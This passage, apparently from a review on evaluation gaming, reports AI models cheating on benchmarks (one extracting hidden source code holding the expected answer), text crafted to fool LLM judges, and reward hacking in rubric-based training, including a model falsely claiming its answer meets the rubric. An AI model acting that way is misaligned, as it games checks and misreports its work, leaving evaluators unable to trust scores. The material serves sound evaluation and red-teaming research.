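A written rule does little if a model can ignore it and keep the points. CAISI recommends discarding runs by hand when violations are rare, and building a check into the scoring when they are common. It has also taken its coding tests offline, but its hacking tests still let models install software and visit a list of approved sites. Banning all internet access in the hacking tests would risk false rejects, because models could fail for lacking tools they would have in real use. CVE-Bench's developers have closed loopholes in the benchmark itself, and ddkang's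 *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes lowered agents' success rates.

### One model, three time horizons

A few cheating runs can change a result greatly if they occur on the most informative tasks. The non-profit METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length here means how long a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon differs from how long the model can keep running.

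In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
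|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and the runs are the same. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable.

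Each treatment has its own bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting it as a success equates finding the answer with working it out. Discarding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

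Counting cheating as failure seems the best default because it gives a model no credit for cheating. But the score still depends on how much cheating the evaluator detects. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with the same policy could still get different results. An evaluator should publish its policy on cheating and the number of affected runs with any score, and preferably the results under alternative policies.

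METR instead relied on further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and came to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### A winning answer with no content

Many tests have no hidden flag or unit test to score against, so a language model judges the answers, and that judge can be fooled. AlpacaEval 2.0 gave a candidate 805 instructions and used a version of GPT-4 to choose between the candidate's answers and those of a reference model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that returned the same text for every instruction. The program's length-adjusted win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time.

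Zheng and colleagues first tried texts that praised themselves or claimed to meet all the criteria, but these won less than 1% of the time. The winning text exploited a missing check in the test's design. The judge received its instructions and both answers in one block, and nothing ensured that an answer stayed within its allotted place. The judge could therefore treat part of the submission as the comparison it was supposed to make.

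Keeping the questions secret would not have helped, because Zheng and colleagues developed the text without using them. Keeping the judge's real instructions private and publishing only reworded versions also failed. In a test with a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, the fixed text still won 92.1% of comparisons. A filter for improbable text missed a simpler version of the attack that won 76.8%.

Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed they were identical. But Zheng and colleagues also showed that the text worked when attached to genuine answers, where a reader might miss it at a quick look. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not accuse any developer of doing this.

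Later work shows that newer judges can resist simple tricks better, although size alone doesn't guarantee it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that are also given a correct reference answer, which should make empty answers easy to reject. They discovered the problem when a training run collapsed because the model had learned to write short openings with no solution, which the judge kept accepting. They then tried ten nearly empty answers, some just a punctuation mark, on several judges. On a set of general questions, LLaMA3-70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 51.4%, compared with 9.0% for the 7-billion version.

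The repair needed fairly little extra data. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to a set of 160,000 used to train judges. In each added example, the answer stopped after its first sentence and was marked wrong. Judges trained on this set accepted almost none of the empty answers, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

That stops one kind of attack, but the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still describes judges as broadly vulnerable, although this conclusion rests on tests of 12 models in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025). More recently, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining several defences helped but did not fully solve the problem.

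### Marker lists for consciousness

An evaluator can read the log of a hacking puzzle to see whether the model solved it. No comparable check exists for consciousness, in the sense of having feelings or sensations from one's own point of view. To assess consciousness in animals, researchers use a kind of rubric, a list of markers, which are behaviours that seem more likely if the animal has feelings, such as tending a wound.

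The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch argued in 2023 that checklists of behaviours used to test for feeling face a "gaming problem" when applied to language models. These models learn from human text, which includes people's descriptions of their pain, moods and inner lives. A model may show a listed behaviour because it learned the pattern from people, whether or not it feels anything.

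Probability theory shows why this weakens the evidence. Let $C$ mean that the system is conscious and $E$ that it shows the marker. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the marker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer gives an unfamiliar animal a 10% chance of being conscious, and that the marker has an 80% chance of appearing if the animal is conscious and 20% if it isn't. Seeing the marker raises the probability of consciousness to about 31%. For a model that would imitate the behaviour whether or not it was conscious, the chances might be 95% and 90%, and the marker would raise the probability only from 10% to 10.5%. A long list of markers doesn't help much if the model could have learned all of them from the same text.

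The argument removes a reason for thinking that language models are conscious, but gives no reason to think that they aren't. It applies less to markers that people rarely write about, because models have fewer examples of them to copy.

One proposed response is to examine how the system works and rely less on the text it produces. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues suggested that researchers use scientific theories of consciousness to derive indicators, which are testable properties of a system's computation. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system. A model can learn to write about having a workspace without having one, so finding a workspace inside the model would be stronger evidence than its text.

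Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They combined 13 theories and informal perspectives with 206 indicators. For most indicators, they asked experts how likely each system was to have them. The evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did against consciousness in ELIZA, a far simpler chatbot. The indicators only partly avoid the gaming problem. Some concern structure, such as whether the system is made of carbon-based molecules, but others concern behaviour, such as performance on visual puzzles.

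Internal indicators also have problems. Experts disagree about which theory is right, and Shiller and colleagues note that every theory can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways. A developer could presumably add a minimal workspace to a model and claim that it meets the indicator, so the gaming would occur in the design instead of the text. Outside researchers also can't inspect the internals of the newest commercial models.

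In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose combining behavioural tests with internal indicators, deliberate changes to the test conditions, and checks on how human observers react to the system's style. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro answered three questions, each in five wordings, and scored 0.80 out of 1 after a penalty for inconsistency. The model failed all four tests in which Hughes and Nguyen changed the conditions, for example by encouraging or discouraging claims about itself, even though asking it to play a fully conscious being had changed its score by only 0.01.

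Hughes and Nguyen could not examine the model's internals and did not run the checks on human observers, so they declined to estimate how likely the model was to be conscious. The behavioural score also needs independent confirmation, because GPT-5.2 Pro judged itself.

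## Telling real improvement from a gamed score

Reading a log can show how a model passed a single test. A score that climbs over weeks of training is harder to interpret, because real learning and gaming both raise it. But researchers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and grade the same answers in several ways.

### How a rubric becomes a training reward

The reward for an answer is its rubric score, the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Mahmoud and colleagues also allow negative weights for faults, and an answer earns the points for a fault by avoiding it, though all the weights in their training data were positive.

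The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question, then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. One false accept can therefore affect the whole group. Suppose four answers deserve 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.6. If the judge wrongly gives the worst answer another 0.2, it scores 0.7 and the average rises to 0.65. Training now encourages the worst answer and discourages the two that deserved 0.6. Fan and Yoon (2026) note in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single wrong credit can reverse an answer's effect on training.

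### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Their rubrics came from RubricHub, a large automatically generated collection. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong, much more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other training settings the same.

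A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the checkpoints but played no part in training. The panel and the training judge saw the same answers, rubrics and grading instructions, so any gap between their scores comes from the judges. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

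To measure gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits that criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums run over all the test questions. If the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 26/40, or 65%. The measure is cautious because a criterion that only two members reject does not count towards the 26.

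| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate covers only the newest credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the score is false. Part of the rate's rise under the weak judge could come from random mistakes rather than gaming, since a judge's random mistakes make up more of the new credits once a model stops improving. But random mistakes wouldn't keep raising the weak judge's score, which rose until around the end of training. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The model really did improve at first, and the best version came about halfway through training.

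Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

They also tested the medical checkpoints on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. These results don't establish whether the answers were better overall, because HealthBench also relies on rubrics, which could have the same omissions as the training rubrics.

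### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass/fail decisions in each field. They used macro-F1, which measures agreement on a scale up to 100 and gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored about 80. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

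By that test, the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong training judge. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's own mistakes. The finding about the weak judge is better supported, because the share of new credits rejected rose steeply and HealthBench also showed a decline. But each configuration was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between runs.

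Using a panel at every checkpoint is also expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much probability it assigned to those answers when given only the question. If training works, the model should come to assign high probability to good answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but an outside auditor often can't.

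### How judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the shop's assistant:

- Accepting part of a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion asks for the return window and instructions for starting a return, and the judge accepts an answer with only the window.
- Treating something unstated as stated (34.6%). The criterion asks the assistant to say who pays for return postage, and the judge infers it from a general promise of easy returns.
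- Checking too loosely (29.4%). The criterion asks for a specific rule about opened goods, and the judge accepts any mention of opened goods.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind of reason accounted for nearly the same share of both judges' errors. A rubric author should therefore look for the same weaknesses in the wording whichever judge will use the rubric. These shares depend on language models, because GPT-5.4 wrote a reason for each error and a smaller model sorted the reasons.

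Splitting compound criteria and avoiding loose wording should both help with the largest group. Under the grading instructions, judges had to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. The instructions made an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", so an author who wants to require every item on a list has to say so.

Fan and Yoon tested whether judges give credit only when the required content is present. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the deletion removed only general statements, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content therefore made less difference than one might expect. The test is easy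 to repeat, but someone should check a sample of the edited answers, because an incomplete deletion would make the judge look worse than it is.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A stronger judge doesn't fix everything. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model they had trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 questions. The same panel compared the answers with and without the rubrics. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the panel switched from the trained model to the original on 304 of 432 questions when the rubrics were removed.

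The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers,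 up from 25.6%, but the rubric-free judges rated them slightly less safe.

System A's perfect score came from an omission in the rubric, which only a change to the rubric can fix. Judge error is a different fault. If the judge credits the shop's assistant for explaining how to return an item when it never did, a better judge or clearer wording may help. To tell the two faults apart, an evaluator changes one thing at a time. Replacing the judge but keeping the rubric exposes judge error, and having the same judges score without the rubric exposes an omission.

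The rubric-free comparison has its own bias, however, toward short answers. Judges were given conciseness as one of the qualities to consider, were told to pay special attention to false claims, and scored factual correctness partly by counting errors. As the answers met more of the "contains something" criteria, they made more factual claims and more wrong ones, but the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. Someone who wants a thorough answer and will check it might reasonably prefer the trained model.

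The reversal was smaller on HealthBench questions. On 33% of them, the trained model did better than the original under the rubric but worse in the rubric-free comparison, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench puts more of its weight, 22.5%, on avoiding errors and unwanted content, which fits the explanation that the balance of criteria caused the decline. But the questions differ too, and Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove this explanation.

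A single total can also hide this kind of trade-off. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into dimensions and found that some dimension scores fell systematically as the total rose. Reporting each dimension's score would at least reveal a decline in anything the rubric already measures.

### Hiding some criteria during training

One remedy is to stop the model from relying on the same criteria at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" therefore earns nothing on the steps that leave that criterion out. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

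They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, as percentages. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
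|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria mostly slowed the late decline and had little effect on the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a science score of 67.5, about ten points higher than the late score from training with half the criteria hidden. But a developer needs a second judge to find the peak, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, while hiding criteria requires no extra judge calls.

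Hiding 60% of the criteria left the medical model slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Shifting weight towards the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse, with a late medical score of 27.0.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because if two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, and report further late gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

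Most of these results come from single training runs. Only one setting was repeated, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to explain that way.

Dropout can't supply a criterion that the author never wrote, so it would not help with System A. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly argues that training-time remedies in general leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes fixing those defects before training begins.

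### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up scores across criteria, which lets easy points make up for a serious failure, as they did for System B. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

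An alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. The grouping happens once for each question, before training.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used two scores from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer gets the important decision right for that user. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, averaged over three training runs.

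| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the summed score raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and shortening the answers recovered almost none. This complicates the distinction between judge error and omission, because a rubric can contain the right criterion, have it marked correctly and still encourage bad answers by how it adds up the points. System B passed the shop's audit for the same reason.

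ProRubric still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. It also does barely better than the simpler method of having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall mark. But an overall mark is harder to challenge than a list of decisions, so an auditor may still prefer the groups.

The results varied by field. Training on the sum also lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them helped little. ProRubric also scored lower than the sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions where breadth is part of the goal. The grouping doesn't make the finished model more expensive to use, but the researchers did not measure whether it makes judging more expensive during training.

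An audit that borrows the idea has to choose its groups carefully. Suppose the shop's ten criteria include three on customer accounts (including privacy), four on manners and form, and three on other matters. System B would lose all its points for the accounts group and fall from 90 to 70, below the pass mark. But System C would lose all its points for the manners group over two minor lapses and fall from 80 to 60. System A would keep its 100 unless a failure clause covered incorrect return terms. Partial credit within groups would lower C's score less, and in the medical experiment it worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, with an appropriateness of 36.3.

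A score can also penalise padding directly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines the usual rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. It uses a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. With equal weights, an answer with a rubric score of 90% and precision of 30% gets 0.45, while one with 70% and 80% gets 0.75. To measure precision, the judge has to assess everything in the answer, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

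### Checking a rise in score

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over to leading commercial systems. But the comparisons work for any candidate whose answers an evaluator can save. An evaluator who sees a score rise can check it in three steps:

1. Have a second judge, from a different developer, grade the old and new answers with the same rubric. Work out what share of the newly credited criteria it rejects, and have a person check some of the disagreements. If the first judge's score rises and the second judge's doesn't, suspect judge error.
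2. Have judges compare the old and new answers without the rubric. Show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour a position. If judges prefer the new answers with the rubric and the old ones without it, look for a missing criterion or a fault in how the rubric adds up the points.
3. Read the highest-scoring new answers in full, and look for phrases that recur across unrelated questions.

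The rubric-free comparison needs more than one judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from its sum-trained science model with answers from the untrained one. Where a judge gave a clear preference, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 90.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it only 1.2% of the time. When judges disagree this much, people who know the subject have to decide.

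Reading individual answers can reveal gaming that average scores don't show. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained first on example answers written to maximise a rubric score, then against a judge. When asked for a physics derivation, the model described the derivation it was supposed to give, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.648 to a differently trained model that wrote out actual formulas.

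A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

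## Attacking the rubric before publication

The checks in the last section detect gaming after a model has trained on a rubric. A rubric's author can look for weaknesses earlier, before anyone's score depends on it, by acting as a dishonest candidate. This review has five steps, starting with the wording of the criteria and ending with a decision about when to stop. Most of the evidence comes from 2026 experiments in which language models filled nearly every role, including the attackers and some of the experts, so the percentages are less reliable than they look.

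### Step 1: Read the criteria for design faults

Some faults are visible without any testing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* lists nine of them in a taxonomy called RIFT. The table gives an example of each that the shop might have written for its support assistant.

| Failure mode | Example in the shop's rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The reply is pleasant," with no description of a pleasant reply |
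| Ungrounded verification | "The return terms are correct," when the judge doesn't have the policy |
| Non-atomicity | "The reply gives the return window and says who pays the postage" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing compares the stated return terms with the policy |
| Misalignment | "The reply recommends another product," which the customer didn't ask for |
| Rigidity | "The reply opens with the words 'Thank you for contacting us'" |
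| Redundancy | "Greets the customer" and "opens with a greeting" as separate criteria |
| Hackability | "The reply refers to the returns policy," which a bare mention satisfies |
| Miscalibrated weighting | More weight on the greeting than on privacy |

Giving this step to a language model produces poor results. RIFT took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for command-line computing tasks, and damaged copies in known ways. When Claude Opus 4.8 was shown a mixture of damaged and undamaged rubrics and asked to name the fault or report none, it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as undamaged and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. An author who asks a model whether a rubric has a fault should therefore expect it to report one whether or not there is one.

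A simple statistical classifier identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics, but it relied on 17 measurements of how each damaged rubric differed from its original. An author with a single draft has no original to compare it with.

Two of the researchers' other ideas are easy to use by hand. One is the content validity ratio, which comes from personnel testing in the 1970s. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ of $N$ members say yes, the ratio is

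$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

If all five members of the shop's panel call privacy essential, its ratio is +1. If only one calls the greeting essential, its ratio is −0.6. The author can then check whether the criteria with the highest ratios also have the highest weights. Of the 48 expert-written rubrics that allowed this comparison, 10 tended to give more weight to the criteria rated less essential. However, GPT-5.5 played all the panel members, so the finding means that a simulated panel disagreed with the experts, who may have been right.

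The other measure, failure score retention, is the highest score a candidate can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the rest. With ten equally weighted criteria, it is 90%, which is how System B passed the shop's audit after revealing a customer's data. The 60 expert-written rubrics averaged 95%. A high figure is harmless if the essential criteria are also required criteria.

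Measures of rubric quality can mislead too. When the researchers merged separate criteria into compound ones, which makes a rubric worse, the criteria's average relevance score rose because each merged criterion covered more of the task. An author who revised a rubric to raise that average would be gaming the measure, so *The Hitchhikers Guide* recommends always reporting the number of criteria alongside the average.

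### Step 2: Attack the wording

A rubric can survive a careful reading and still be easy to fool. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use an invented 60-day return window like System A's to make this point: a judge with a vague criterion may give a fluent, false answer a high score. They test for such weaknesses with three language models in separate roles:

1. An attacker reads a criterion and writes a response meant to score highly on it while violating its intent.
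2. A judge scores the response on that criterion from 0 to 10.
3. If the score is high, a verifier decides whether the response is genuinely good or an exploit.

The verifier isn't shown the attack strategy or the judge's score, since either could sway its decision. An appendix instead describes a verifier that isn't told which criterion was targeted. Anyone who repeats the test has to choose between these two versions. A verifier that can't see the criterion can judge whether a response is good in general, but not whether it violates that criterion's purpose.

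The result is the Verified Fool Rate, the share of all attempts that score highly and that the verifier confirms as exploits:

$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]\, v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $s_i$ is the judge's score for attempt $i$, and $\tau$ is the threshold for a high score. The bracketed term is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is 1 if the verifier confirms an exploit. Roy and colleagues set the threshold at 7 and made 500 attempts on each criterion. A rubric's overall rate is the average of the rates for its criteria.

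Suppose one of the shop's criteria is "The reply explains how to return an item." Its criteria are yes/no, so a high score means a tick. The attacker makes 50 attempts, and the judge ticks 30 of them. The verifier finds that 20 of those 30 replies wouldn't help anyone return an item, so the Verified Fool Rate is 20/50, or 40%. The other ten ticked replies were useful explanations, so those attempts didn't fool the judge. Dividing by 30 instead of 50 would give 67%, the share of this attacker's ticks that are false.

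With 50 attempts, the margin of error on the 40% is about 14 percentage points either way. If the shop rewrote the criterion and got 30% from another 50 attempts, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The verifier also makes mistakes. Three people checked its decisions on 42 high-scoring responses, some from the attacker and some ordinary. The verifier had flagged 22 as exploits, and the people agreed on 16 of these. They also found three exploits among the 20 it had cleared. If the shop's verifier erred at the same rates, about 15 of the 20 replies it flagged would be real exploits, as would one or two of the ten it accepted, giving a corrected rate of about 32%. The sample is small, but these errors show why somebody should read a batch of the verifier's decisions before trusting the rate.

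Roy and colleagues used the protocol on rubrics from six methods, including their own. Five of the methods derive criteria from pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. The sixth, AgentEval, derives them from a task description. The table shows three of the measures, averaged over four collections of responses. Structure is the average number of basic design checks, out of five, that a criterion passes. Agreement between judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

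| Method | Structure | Agreement between judges | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 29.7% |

No method scored best on every measure. CritiQ had the best-formed criteria in this group, but nearly 44% of the attacks on them worked, so a rubric that passes the first step still needs the second.

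Agreement between judges did not predict resistance to attack either. AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement, but attacks on Inverse CAI's criteria succeeded far more often. On HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies, judges using Inverse CAI's criteria agreed at 0.81, and 68.7% of the attacks succeeded. Judges can agree closely because they all read a criterion equally loosely, so a publisher's report of high agreement does not prove that a rubric is good.

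The rate can also be low because the criteria rarely apply. In one of the collections, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, so the attacker often had nothing to exploit. Specific criteria give an attacker something definite to exploit. For example, one PReMISE criterion requires a response to derive its claims from reported evidence. If the judge doesn't check that the evidence supports the claims, a response can earn credit by looking well sourced. Roy and colleagues see this exposure as a consequence of making criteria precise enough to apply, and they prefer repairing such criteria to making them vaguer. The rate is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same rubric under the same attacker.

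Finding a coverage gap like the one that let System A through requires attacking the rubric as a whole rather than one criterion at a time.

### Step 3: Repair the rubric and attack it again

When an attack exploits the wording, the author can edit the criterion. Roy and colleagues allow seven types of edit, shown here with examples for the shop:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Applicability gate | "Apply this only if the customer asks about a return." |
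| Do-not-reward clause | "Give no credit for headings or lists that add no information." |
| Maximum-score cap | "Give at most 2 out of 10 if any return term is wrong." |
| Decomposition | Separate criteria for the return window and the postage |
| Abstract-to-observable rewrite | "Names the next thing the customer must do" in place of "is helpful" |
| False-positive anchor | "Naming the returns policy without stating its terms does not count." |
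| Non-compensation rule | "If the terms are wrong, clear writing cannot raise the mark above 2." |

A language model proposes edits to a criterion after seeing examples of the judge's decisions on it. The examples include exploits the judge accepted and good responses it rejected. The rejected responses should discourage edits that only make the criterion harsher. A revised criterion can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming, and it can't contain examples tied to one topic. Without these limits, a criterion could easily turn into a list of past attacks that no judge would apply consistently.

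A revision replaces the old criterion only if it lowers the Verified Fool Rate on responses set aside for testing and keeps agreement between judges within a chosen tolerance. When the researchers allowed no loss of agreement in that test, the average rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, though agreement in the final audit fell from 0.531 to 0.519. When they ignored agreement and minimised the rate alone, the rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

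The repairs helped, but more than a third of the attacks still worked after the more cautious version of the repairs. The same attacker, judge and verifier were used before and after, so a different attacker might find the repaired criteria easier or harder to game. The repaired rubrics also had 18 criteria instead of 20, and dropping two could account for part of the drop in successful attacks.

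A rubric needs to be accurate as well as resistant to attack. With the repaired criteria, judges picked the preferred response from a pair 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% before. A separate repair, which drops criteria that don't favour the preferred response often enough, raised accuracy to 68.6% but left the Verified Fool Rate at 43.2%. Even that accuracy is modest, since DeepSeek-V3 was right 68.6% of the time when it gave a direct verdict with these criteria and 67.8% with no rubric.

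Closing a coverage gap requires adding a criterion rather than rewording an existing one. While Rubric Dropout and ProRubric change how training uses a rubric's existing criteria, two other methods turn successful attacks into new criteria. These two methods write a separate rubric for each question, but an author can follow the same steps for a rubric that covers many cases.

In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. The attack counts only if the judge gives the response full marks and another model confirms a serious defect. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name.

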